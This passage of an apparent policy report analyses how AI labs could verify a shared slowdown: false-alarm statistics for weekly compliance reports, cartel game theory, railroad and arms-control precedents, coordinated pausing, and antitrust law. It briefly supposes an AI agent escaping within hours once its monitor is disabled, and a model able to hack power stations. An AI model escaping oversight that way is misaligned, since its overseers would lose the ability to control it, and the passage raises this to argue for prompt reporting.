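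| Reporting interval | Reports a year from five labs | Average false alarms a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 260 | 2.6 | 93% |
| Every two weeks | 130 | 1.3 | 73% |
| Monthly | 60 | 0.6 | 45% |
| Quarterly | 20 | 0.2 | 18% |

To keep the chance of a false alarm in a year of weekly reports to 10%, the labs would have to cut the error rate to about one in 2,500 reports. If each report answered several questions, the error rate per answer would have to be even lower. With three answers per report, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the labs together could expect almost eight false alarms a year.

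More frequent reports also take more of the evaluators' time. If tracing a sample of chip time takes 25 hours, as in the earlier weekly statement, five labs would need 6,500 hours of tracing a year for weekly reports, roughly four people's full-time work, and 1,500 hours for monthly ones.

Most bad reports would be false alarms if real breaches were rare. Suppose a lab is breaking its promise in one of every 520 reports, and that reports catch 80% of breaches but wrongly flag an honest lab 1% of the time. Among 52,000 reports, there would be 100 breaches, 80 of them caught, and about 519 false alarms. A single bad report would therefore be a poor reason for a rival to abandon an agreement, because the chance that the lab had cheated would be only about 13%.

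### Would a second bad week settle the matter?

The labs could agree to respond only after two bad reports in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that this happens to any honest lab during the year is about 2.5%. Two bad reports are also much stronger evidence of cheating than one. If the 100 breaches in the last example all continued into a second week, evaluators would flag 64 of them twice, along with only about five honest labs. A rival could then be about 92% confident that a lab flagged twice had cheated.

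Requiring two bad reports in a row before responding adds another week of delay. If checking takes three days and neither report misses the breach, the longest detection lag rises from ten days to 17. But if a weekly check has only a one in five chance of finding a secret training run, the first bad report takes five weeks on average, and two in a row take 30. Responding to any two bad reports within eight weeks would cut that 30-week average to about 11 weeks, but would raise the yearly chance of a false accusation to about 15%.

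These figures assume that each week's errors are independent of the previous week's, which is unlikely for errors in classifying research. If evaluators mistake a safety project for capabilities research one week, they will probably do so again the next, because the project, the definitions and the software that sorts the jobs will all be the same. If the overall false-alarm rate stays at 1% but each false alarm has a 50% chance of recurring the following week, the yearly chance that at least one honest lab gets two bad reports in a row rises from 2.5% to almost 50%.

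Errors can also affect several labs at once. If evaluators use the same AI model to sort every lab's jobs, an update to that model might cause it to count a common kind of safety training as capabilities research. All five labs could then appear to break their promises in the same week. A sudden change at every lab should first lead people to suspect the measurement, but a rival might instead conclude that the agreement had collapsed.

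A second check is much more useful if it uses a different method. After an alarm from the job log, another evaluator could look at electricity records, read the code behind the disputed job or talk to the staff who ran it. Running the same classifier again would mostly repeat any mistake it made.

### Why might honest firms punish one another?

Ignoring an alarm can be dangerous even when every firm suspects it is false. Green and Porter study this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), using the example of a cartel, a group of competing firms that agree to restrict output and keep prices high. In their model, firms can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls if a member secretly produces too much, but also if customers happen to buy less.

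The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all compete freely for a fixed number of periods and then return to the cartel's restricted output. If the rule is well chosen, no firm gains by cheating, so in equilibrium nobody cheats and weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but still start the price wars, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

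The same reasoning applies to labs that respond to a bad report by racing for a while. In the earlier example, a lab earned 6 a week by cooperating, 10 by cheating unseen and 2 by racing. A week of cheating therefore gains it 4, and each week of racing costs it about 4. Suppose the weekly reports raise an alarm with probability *q* if one lab is cheating and *f* if every lab is honest. Cheating raises the chance of a race by *q* − *f*, so deterrence requires that *q* − *f*, multiplied by the discounted cost of the race, be at least 4. If a lab values next week's earnings at 0.95 times this week's, the shortest races that deter cheating are:

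| Chance of an alarm if a lab cheats (*q*) | Chance of an alarm if all are honest (*f*) | Shortest race that deters cheating | Honest lab's average weekly payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 2 weeks | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5% | 2 weeks | 5.7 |
| 20% | 1% | 7 weeks | 5.8 |
| 20% | 5% | 15 weeks | 4.6 |
| 20% | 10% | No length is enough | 2 |

Five labs with a 1% error rate each would have an *f* of about 5%. With good detection, they would lose little from occasional false alarms. With poor detection, they would have to race for 15 weeks after each alarm, and honest labs would lose almost a quarter of the value of cooperating. In the bottom row, false alarms are so common that the labs would race too often for cooperation to be worth protecting.

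The price-war model suits grain or oil cartels better than frontier AI labs. A price war costs a cartel money, and then it ends. Two weeks of racing between AI labs might produce a dangerous AI system or a lasting lead, and the labs could not reverse either. Labs therefore have good reason to look for a penalty that deters cheating without leading every lab to abandon restraint.

### Can faster reports weaken cooperation?

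When players can see exactly what the others do, shortening the reporting lag helps cooperation in much the same way as making the players more patient. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that the two changes can have opposite effects when players see only noisy signs of one another's conduct. Greater patience still helps, but if the players are already patient, reporting the signs sooner makes cooperation harder, and so does letting the players change their actions more often.

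Waiting helps because players can judge many signs together. Suppose a weekly check flags an honest lab 10% of the time and a cheating lab 40% of the time. If rivals retaliate after every flag, an honest lab will suffer an average of 1.3 retaliations a quarter. Now suppose the evaluators release all 13 weeks of results together at the end of the quarter, and rivals retaliate only if there are five or more flags. An honest lab will reach five flags less than once in 150 quarters on average, while a lab that cheats throughout the quarter will reach five about 65% of the time.

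Keeping the results secret in the meantime also helps, because a lab that does not know its score cannot tell when it is safe to cheat. If a lab could see that its first ten reports were clean, it could cheat for the last three weeks without any risk, since it would get at most three flags and the threshold is five.

But pooled reports are bad at deterring a short burst of cheating. One week of cheating would raise a lab's chance of reaching five flags only from about 0.6% to 1.3%, and a lab that could finish an important training run in two weeks might accept that risk. Holding results for a quarter also brings back the 94-day lag. As the earlier inequality on detection lags showed, it is doubtful that labs would be patient enough for such a lag if the race could end within months.

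The labs could avoid much of this conflict by treating clear and doubtful evidence differently. Evaluators could collect data every week and immediately report clear evidence, such as an unexplained 10,000-chip training job. If a lab's capabilities share rose by less than the margin of error, the evaluators could wait and judge the average over several weeks.

The kind of event that a report records matters too. Pearce and colleagues find that frequent observation does much more harm when the signs are good news and players have to infer cheating from their absence. Suppose a lab that keeps its promise to invest in safety completes a safety project in 10% of weeks, and a lab that breaks it does so in 5%. A week without a completed project is almost as likely at the honest lab (90%) as at the other (95%), so it is very weak evidence of cheating. A secret training run is bad news that should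 almost never turn up at an honest lab, so finding one in a single week is strong evidence of cheating.

### What happened when railroads shared weekly figures?

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railroads that carried grain, flour and provisions from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. It set an official rate and allotted each railroad a share of the traffic. It was legal because the United States had not yet passed an antitrust law. Members received weekly figures on shipments, and the *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune* printed weekly statistics on the cartel.

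Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used 328 weeks of these records, from January 1880 to April 1886, to test whether the railroads alternated between cooperation and price wars. The official rate averaged about 25 cents per 100 pounds of grain but ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013, *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*). Weekly shipments varied even more, from under 5,000 tons to over 76,000.

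A low rate could mean a price war or low demand, so Porter estimated two equations together. One explained how much grain the railroads carried, using the rate, the month and whether ships could use the Great Lakes. The other explained the rate, using the amount carried, changes in the railroads' routes and membership, and whether they were cooperating that week. He considered the press's record of cheating unreliable, so he treated cooperation as hidden and estimated which weeks fitted cooperation better than a price war.

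Porter rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained the prices. He estimated that 246 weeks were cooperative and 82 were price wars, while press reports indicated only 203 cooperative weeks. Mariuzzo and Walsh re-estimated his model and found that rates for the same volume of grain were about 87% higher in cooperative weeks than in price wars, or about 44% higher when they used the press record instead.

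| Year | Weeks in the data | Price-war weeks, by Porter's estimate | Price-war weeks, by press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 1881 | 52 | 26 | 37 |
| 1882 | 52 | 11 | 4 |
| 1883 | 52 | 0 | 5 |
| 1884 | 52 | 19 | 30 |
| 1885 | 52 | 26 | 40 |
| 1886 | 16 | 0 | 9 |

Weekly figures thus did not prevent price wars, but the railroads went back to cooperating after each one. Porter estimates that they were in price wars for about a quarter of the weeks, which is a lot of conflict to accept in order to maintain an agreement.

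The cause of the price wars is harder to establish. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, compared two explanations. In Green and Porter's, a price war starts when bad luck looks like cheating. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner proposed instead that firms are most tempted to undercut one another when demand is high and likely to fall. Ellison found some support for Green and Porter's explanation.

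He also looked for signs that a particular railroad had provoked its rivals. For each week, he calculated whether any member had carried an unusually large or small share of the grain, compared with its previous 12 weeks or with its allotment. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, he found little evidence that any of these four measures triggered wars, but unexpected changes in total demand did.

Mariuzzo and Walsh reached a similar conclusion using grain prices. They compared the New York price that traders had expected with the actual price, and found that large surprises made the cartel more likely to break down. A surprise in the New York market affected every railroad, so it was not evidence against any one of them. But a railroad that lost business had only shipment figures and official rates to go on, so it could not easily tell whether the market had changed or a rival was giving secret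 discounts.

This is only one cartel, and its historians disagree about which weeks were price wars. It also made customers pay more for the same service, whereas labs promise to benefit the public. But the case supports two cautions about weekly lab reports. Frequent figures can leave the most important question unanswered if they measure the wrong thing, as the cartel's shipment figures did when the real doubt was about secret discounts. Reports should also cover conditions that affect all labs, such as a chip shortage or a change in the classifier, in enough detail to keep labs from blaming each other for them.

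### How did arms-control treaties set their intervals?

Amodei compares limits on AI with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, set different deadlines for different kinds of information. The two sides exchanged full data on their missiles, bombers and launchers every six months. They generally reported changes, such as the transfer or destruction of a missile, within five days, and gave at least 24 hours' notice before launching a ballistic missile.

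These intervals suited different dangers. Large missile forces take years to build, so a full count twice a year was enough to show the trend. The five-day notices kept the lists current, so inspectors arriving at a base at short notice could compare what they saw with what the other side had declared. Advance notice of a launch reduced the danger of mistaking a test for an attack.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, bases its detection goals on how long a country would need to turn that material into bomb parts. It aims to detect a missing bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. The goal is three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, which a country would first have to extract, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The agency estimates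 that the most usable material could be turned into bomb parts in as little as seven to ten days, so even the one-month goal is a compromise between danger and the burden of inspection.

Labs could choose their intervals in the same way, by asking how soon a breach would do irreversible damage. An agent could escape within hours if its monitor were disabled, so a lab should report a disabled monitor the same day. A secret training run usually takes weeks or months, so a weekly check would normally find it in time for rivals to respond. A lab's total stock of chips changes slowly, so a full count every quarter would be enough if the lab reported large deliveries as they arrived. Labs would therefore combine weekly reports with same-day notices and occasional thorough reviews.

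### What should follow a bad report?

Suppose the weekly statement on Lab A lists a training job above the agreed threshold, and Lab A says that it was a hardware test. A graded response would give Lab A a chance to prove this before Lab B gave up its own restraint. One possible timetable is:

| Step | What happens | Deadline after the bad report |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Lab A stops the disputed job, explains it and hands over the records | 2 days |
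| Inspection | Evaluators from another organisation check the explanation by a different method | 7 days |
| Time to correct | If there was a breach, Lab A ends the job, locks away the resulting model and corrects its log | 14 days |
| Suspension | If Lab A has not corrected the breach, its rivals may exceed the commitment by a limited amount for a fixed time | From day 14 |

The early steps filter out false alarms with little effort. Suppose the labs have 2.6 false alarms a year, as before. If good records clear up 80% of them at the query stage, about one every two years will reach an inspection. If the inspectors wrongly confirm 5% of those, an honest lab will face suspension about once in 38 years. Wrongful suspensions would be more frequent if the inspectors relied on the same faulty classification as the original report, so they should use a different method.

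A graded response also gives a cheating lab more time. The bad report can arrive up to ten days after the breach begins, and suspension can take another 14. If the labs had agreed to work at 60% of full speed, a lab that kept going at full speed for all 24 days would gain almost ten days of full-speed work. Stopping the disputed job within two days of the report limits the gain to about five days. This interim stop is the most important part of the timetable, because a lab could otherwise argue about definitions until the run was finished.

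False alarms would interrupt some work at honest labs. If the five labs together had 2.6 false alarms a year, and each stopped one job for five days, they would lose 13 job-days a year. Most labs could tolerate that, but they would want the right to restart as soon as the inspectors cleared them. They might also exempt jobs that keep customers' services or safety monitors running.

Correcting a breach has to remove the benefit the lab gained from it. If Lab A gained five days by training early, it could keep the model unused and delay its next run by at least five days. Correcting only the log would leave it ahead. If the inspectors find that Lab A falsified its records, or if it has already broken the same promise that year, the labs could skip the correction period and move directly to suspension.

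Suspension should also be limited. Lab B might be allowed to run one training job of the same size, with the original promise taking effect again a month later unless the labs decide otherwise. Without an end date, each lab could treat the other's retaliation as a new breach. The agreement should also cover what happens among the other labs. If one defection released all five labs from their promises, a lab that disliked the agreement could end it for everyone by breaking it once. The four honest labs might instead stay bound to one another under a somewhat looser limit.

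New START is an example of partial suspension. After Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the United States stopped sending its half-yearly data and later most of its notifications, but said it would resume both if Russia complied again. Both countries continued to announce ballistic missile launches. Russia did not return to compliance, so the case is poor evidence that graded pressure works, but it shows that rivals can keep their most important warnings after much of an agreement has failed.

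### When should every lab stop?

Some bad reports concern a dangerous model instead of a dishonest lab, and speeding up would then be the worst response. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for this in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
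3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who also pause similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards, ideally under outside supervision.
5. The developers resume only after the model and its safeguards meet a safety threshold.

The pause would cover training, release and the publication of related research, and developers would restrict access to similar models already in use. Alaga and Schuett think the threshold for resuming might need to be higher than the one for pausing, with harder and more varied tests.

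The graded response starts when a lab's honesty is in doubt and ends by loosening the obligations of that lab's rivals. This could conflict with coordinated pausing, which tightens every lab's obligations when there is evidence of danger. Suppose Lab A secretly trains a model that turns out to be able to hack into power stations. Lab B might be free to train a similar model under the graded response, but would have to stop under coordinated pausing. An agreement that included both should state that the pause takes priority, and should compensate Lab B in some other way, such as a longer pause for Lab A.

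False alarms also waste much more time when every lab has to stop. If the 2.6 false alarms a year from weekly reports each paused all five labs for two weeks, the labs would lose 26 of their 260 lab-weeks, or a tenth of the year. Alaga and Schuett want pauses to be rare, so they favour a very high threshold, though they acknowledge that this makes it easier to miss a dangerous model. Too many needless pauses could also teach people to ignore justified ones. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a failed test triggers a response whenever it occurs, and there is no set reporting interval.

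Alaga and Schuett compare four ways to organise the pause. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, give a shared auditor the power to announce a pause, or follow a legal requirement. Under a contract, a lab might pay the penalty and continue, so Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue. They think a legal requirement would eventually be best, but in 2023 they considered the shared auditor close to the best balance between effectiveness and what labs might accept. The auditor would test every lab's models in the same way, notify the other labs so that they didn't have to talk directly, and decide when each could resume.

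A lab could also misuse a pause by dishonestly reporting a danger. The leader might do this to stop its rivals from catching up, or a trailing lab might do it to gain time. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and whistleblower protection, since several teams would probably have to cooperate in such a deception. A rival could similarly misuse the graded response by making groundless complaints to stop Lab A's training jobs. Letting only evaluators start a query would make this harder.

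Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts could support this principle without agreeing on which capabilities were dangerous enough or who would decide. Alaga and Schuett also say that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits they expect.

### How could the first promise take effect?

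Graded responses and pauses matter only after labs have promised something. To encourage such promises, AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks labs' safety practices, recommends conditional commitments. When a measure would be useful if every frontier lab took it but costly and ineffective for one lab alone, the lab should promise to take it once it has assurance that all the others will too. It should also explain what would give it that assurance.

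If each lab promises to slow down after it sees the others slow down, none will start. The labs can avoid this by each promising to slow down if the others make a matching promise. An evaluator could hold the signed promises and announce that all of them take effect on the same Monday. This also reduces, but does not remove, the temptation Fudenberg and Koh identified for each firm to keep going until it sees the other stop.

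If a promise takes effect only when every lab signs, any one lab can block it. If five labs are each 90% likely to sign, and their decisions are independent, there is a 59% chance that all five sign and about a 92% chance that at least four do. Labs might therefore agree to start with four, provided the missing lab is not the leader. The terms could also depend on how many labs join, such as a 25% cap on capabilities research if four join and a 15% cap if all five do.

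The wording of the condition also determines what happens after a bad report. If Lab B promised to slow down only "while it has assurance" that Lab A is doing the same, it could claim that one false alarm had removed the assurance and start racing at once. Under a better condition, assurance would end only when an inspection confirms a breach and Lab A fails to correct it. The agreement would still start with the conditional commitment, but a bad report could end it only through the graded response.

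### How should labs treat a late or missing report?

A sensible rule would treat a missing report as "could not tell", which in the earlier example led to a second inspection within three days. If a missing report had no consequences, a lab could cheat in any week and send nothing, but if it counted as a breach, a broken server or an evaluator's illness could threaten the agreement.

If a report is late, the next one should cover the missing days so that no evidence is lost. The lab should still send the hash of its job log on time, so that it cannot use the delay to rewrite the log. A missing hash would need much more explanation than a report that was late because the evaluator needed two more days to check the bills.

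Repeated lateness is more suspicious than a single delay. If an honest lab misses 2% of its weekly deadlines at random, it will be late about once a year. Its chance of being late three or more times in a quarter is only about 0.2%, and the chance of this happening to any of five such labs in a year is about 4%. Three late reports in a quarter could therefore trigger a full inspection. However, delays are not always random. A lab moving its records to a new system may be late for a month, and it could avoid suspicion by telling the evaluators beforehand and giving them access to the old system.

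The statement should also record who caused the delay. A lab that withheld its electricity records should not get the same treatment as one that delivered everything to an overworked evaluator.

### What about labs that never join?

Rivals would receive no reports about a lab that has made no promises, but that lab could still ruin the agreement. Alaga and Schuett note that one developer outside a pause might be enough to cause severe harm, and members may refuse to slow down while an outsider catches up.

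Some outsiders object to the idea itself. The Times of Israel reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, criticised Amodei's plan because a few powerful labs in one country would agree on standards and speed limits for everyone. Labs such as Cohere might be more willing to join if they had a say in the definitions and smaller companies could submit simpler reports. A company far behind the frontier could also stay out without much effect on the leaders, so it would not need weekly checks until it approached an agreed threshold.

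Chinese labs are a harder case. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought that a pause would give them little chance to catch up. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to limit China's supply of chips, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage Chinese companies from building frontier language models. The last reason is much weaker now that Chinese labs are close behind American ones. Short pauses would still use up little of the American labs' lead of six or seven months, but a year of slower progress might use up most of it.

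The railroads also faced competition from ships on the Great Lakes, which carried far more grain than the cartel did. Mariuzzo and Walsh model the railroads as setting their rates in response to the price of going by water. The cartel survived this competition for years, but new railroads caused trouble. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* finds that their entry helps explain why the cartel lowered its official rate. The Chicago and Atlantic entered in mid-1883, and 1884 and 1885 were two of the three worst years for price wars, though unexpected changes in demand may explain much of that.

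Labs could similarly let their limits depend on outsiders' progress. For example, they might cap capabilities research at 15% while the best outside model is at least six months behind, and at 30% if the gap falls to three months. An evaluator could estimate the gap by testing released models. This would be safer than letting members estimate it, since they might exaggerate the outsider's progress to justify speeding up. But the evaluator's estimate would be late and could miss models that an outsider used only internally, so members might loosen their limits too slowly.

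Alaga and Schuett advise members not to retaliate against developers that stay out, because American antitrust law might forbid it. They suggest instead that cloud companies could write pauses into their terms of service, which would apply to any lab that rents their chips, whether or not it had joined. The pauses would not affect a lab that uses its own data centres, and a cloud company that also builds AI models would gain the power to cut off its competitors' access to its chips.

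## What may competitors tell one another, and who should see it?

Suppose Labs A and B, which compete for the same customers, have each promised to hold back a training run, and every Wednesday they tell each other how they are doing it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it applies to both the promise and the weekly exchange. The promise may be an illegal limit on output. Even if it is legal, exchanging current information may help the labs coordinate in other ways, such as timing releases or raising prices together.

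### Is a promise to slow down an illegal limit on output?

American courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. According to Holland & Knight, the choice between these approaches would decide a case about pacing. A bare agreement to restrict output is illegal per se, and a safety motive is unlikely to make it lawful.

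The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous designs. The Court would not consider whether competition was bad for safety, which it regarded as a question for Congress. A lab's argument that a pause lets it sell a safer product would be much like the one the engineers made.

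The legal risk depends on what the labs promise. An agreement to run the same safety tests before release resembles ordinary standard-setting, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. A joint delay or a 15% cap on capabilities research is much closer to a limit on output. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks that a coordinated pause could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as an output restriction. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers the rule of reason a fragile defence for such a pact.

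Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint research projects by the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could extend these protections to pauses that respond to a specific danger, as long as they are temporary and open to review.

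A lab can legally slow down on its own and tell the public that it has done so. The legal danger comes from agreeing with a rival to slow down together. The conditional commitments described earlier raise this danger, because a lab that promises to slow down if its rivals do is inviting them to agree. If an evaluator held five signed promises and announced that they all took effect on the same day, a plaintiff could easily prove that an agreement existed.

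### What did the lumber cases decide?

Two Supreme Court cases from the 1920s show how much the form of an information exchange matters. *American Column and Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921) concerned 365 hardwood producers who made about a third of the country's supply. Every day, each producer sent its trade association a list of its sales, with prices and buyers' names. Each week, the association sent every member a detailed report of the others' sales. Members met often, and the association's statistician warned them against overproduction. Prices rose sharply.

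The Court found the scheme illegal. It said that genuine competitors do not send their rivals "daily, weekly and monthly reports of the minutest details of their business". It also objected that the members had their books audited for one another's benefit and gave details of their business to an expert they jointly employed. An evaluator whom several labs pay to inspect their records could look uncomfortably similar.

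*Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925) concerned 22 companies that made most of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring. They sent their association weekly sales reports. The association returned only combined figures for completed sales, without identifying the companies, and shared them with trade journals and the Department of Commerce. The Supreme Court found this legal. Frequent collection was therefore not illegal in itself, as long as the members could not use the results to follow one another's current business.

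For many years, companies could also rely on a "safety zone" that the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described in 1996. The agencies wrote it for exchanges of prices and costs in health care, but companies in other industries followed it too. An exchange qualified if a third party managed it, the data were more than three months old, and each published statistic combined data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25%. The statistics also had to be combined so that nobody could work out an individual company's figures. The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the FTC did the same in July. This did not make such exchanges illegal, but companies no longer had a simple way to know that theirs was safe.

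| | American Column: illegal | Maple Flooring: legal | Former safety zone | Weekly lab statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Age of the information** | Days | Completed sales only | Over three months | Three to ten days |
| **Identifies each company?** | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Content** | Individual sales, prices and buyers | Averages and totals | Combined prices or costs | Whether one lab kept its promises |
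| **Who receives it?** | Members | Members, trade journals and government | Companies in the survey | Rival labs |

A weekly statement about a named lab therefore has the features that are riskiest under these rules. The labs could not remove them without losing most of the benefit. If they waited until their data were three months old, a breach would stay hidden for at least three months, however often they reported. Combining the figures would hide which lab had cheated. Suppose five labs of equal size are all at a 15% cap on capabilities research, and one secretly raises its share to 35%. The combined share would rise from 15% to 19%. Each of the other four would know that a lab had broken its promise, but not which of its four competitors it was.

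The statement's content is less risky than its form. An answer such as "none found" mentions no prices, sales or customers, so it would be much less useful to a cartel than a list of hardwood sales. A compute share is more sensitive. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* places discussions of training investment, model capabilities and release timing close to the line between safety work and illegal coordination. A lab that reports using 40% of its compute on one training run tells its rivals something about all three.

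### Do the labs need an exemption?

Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. Holland & Knight note that a footnote mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes this as a request to let labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

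Three days after the essay appeared, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said that no waiver was necessary. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Lehane and Amodei may disagree less than it seems, since Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that the three companies' talks appear to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow down. OpenAI seems to have been less sure that coordinating an industry-wide slowdown would be legal, since it reportedly asked members of Congress about this (Asianet Newsable, citing Wired).

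Lehane compared the talks to cooperation between airlines. American airlines pool safety data through a programme with the Federal Aviation Administration, which removes identifying details. But in 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines for using a shared database of fares to negotiate price increases. The airlines' experience supports sharing reports of near misses much more than agreeing to fly less.

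Current and former antitrust officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from challengers. His predecessor Lina Khan argued that existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. These comments do not settle whether labs may slow down together, which Mondaq points out raises greater concerns than each company choosing to pace itself.

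Aidan Gomez of Cohere objects to a few labs setting standards for everyone and fears that such rules would help those labs keep their lead, according to Infocom, a Greek technology publication. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller companies. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, argues that companies helping to set a safety threshold gain influence over when a rival's model can pass it. Its clearest example is Project Glasswing, in which companies share security information and receive exclusive access to one of Anthropic's models.

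This objection is strong when labs decide together what everyone must do before selling a model, because a large lab can afford a $20 million set of tests that would bankrupt a small one. The objection is weaker when five leading labs report on limits that bind only themselves, since a slowdown by the leaders gives smaller companies time to catch up. Customers might still wait longer for better models and pay more in the meantime. An exemption could reduce these dangers if it expired after a fixed time and did not cover sharing information about prices, customers or release dates.

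Antitrust experts seem to prefer guidance to a formal exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow down for safety reasons should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. One contributor argued that agencies should not weigh competitive harm against safety benefits at all, partly because of the engineers' case. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors and published only a handful of their answers, so the collection is useful for its arguments but is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks.

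Guidance would not stop private lawsuits. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the calls for a slowdown. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements. According to Legal 500, the plaintiffs filed it in San Francisco on 18 September and treat Amodei's essay as an offer that his rivals accepted in public messages the same day. The case was still undecided on 19 November. Endorsing an essay is weak evidence of an agreement to restrict output, particularly when the only firm pledges concerned evaluators. A signed agreement with weekly reports would give future plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

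### What have Congress and the agencies done?

The Justice Department and the FTC have no general guidelines in force on collaboration between competitors. Under their 2000 guidelines, they would not challenge most collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The leading AI labs together have far more than that, so the guidelines would hardly have helped them. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance* lists information and data sharing among the possible topics. The agencies had issued no replacement by July, and in November the Chamber's contributors were still calling for guidance on AI.

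Under a narrower 2014 policy, sharing technical information about cyberattacks is unlikely to break antitrust law. Congress added an exemption for such sharing in 2015. In September 2026, Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 policy for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern, but said none had asked. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

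Labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. A letter would suit a detailed scheme better than a general policy would, because the labs could submit the exact questions, the list of recipients and the rules for handling a bad report. But a favourable letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and the labs would have to ask again if they added a new kind of promise.

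Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether that exemption survived later negotiations. In September, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* said Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation before the end of the year.

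Other bills would mostly send information to the government. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require audits twice a year. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) covers a bill from Senator Mark Warner. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third proposal, according to Infocom.

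| Proposal | What it would do | How it would affect weekly reports between labs |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and Schiff | Protect labs that share information about certain threats | Probably protects news of an escaped model, but not a compute share or a promise to delay training |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Require outside audits twice a year and incident reports to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day | Could improve the evidence behind the reports, but would not send it to rivals every week |
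| Warner | Create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents | Depends on who can see the reports |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Let the commerce secretary test new models before release | Little, since tests would follow releases rather than a weekly schedule |

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories of the White House Accord have since agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have the board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. But officials' approval does not make an agreement between competitors legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and accepted their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it.

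### Would European law be easier?

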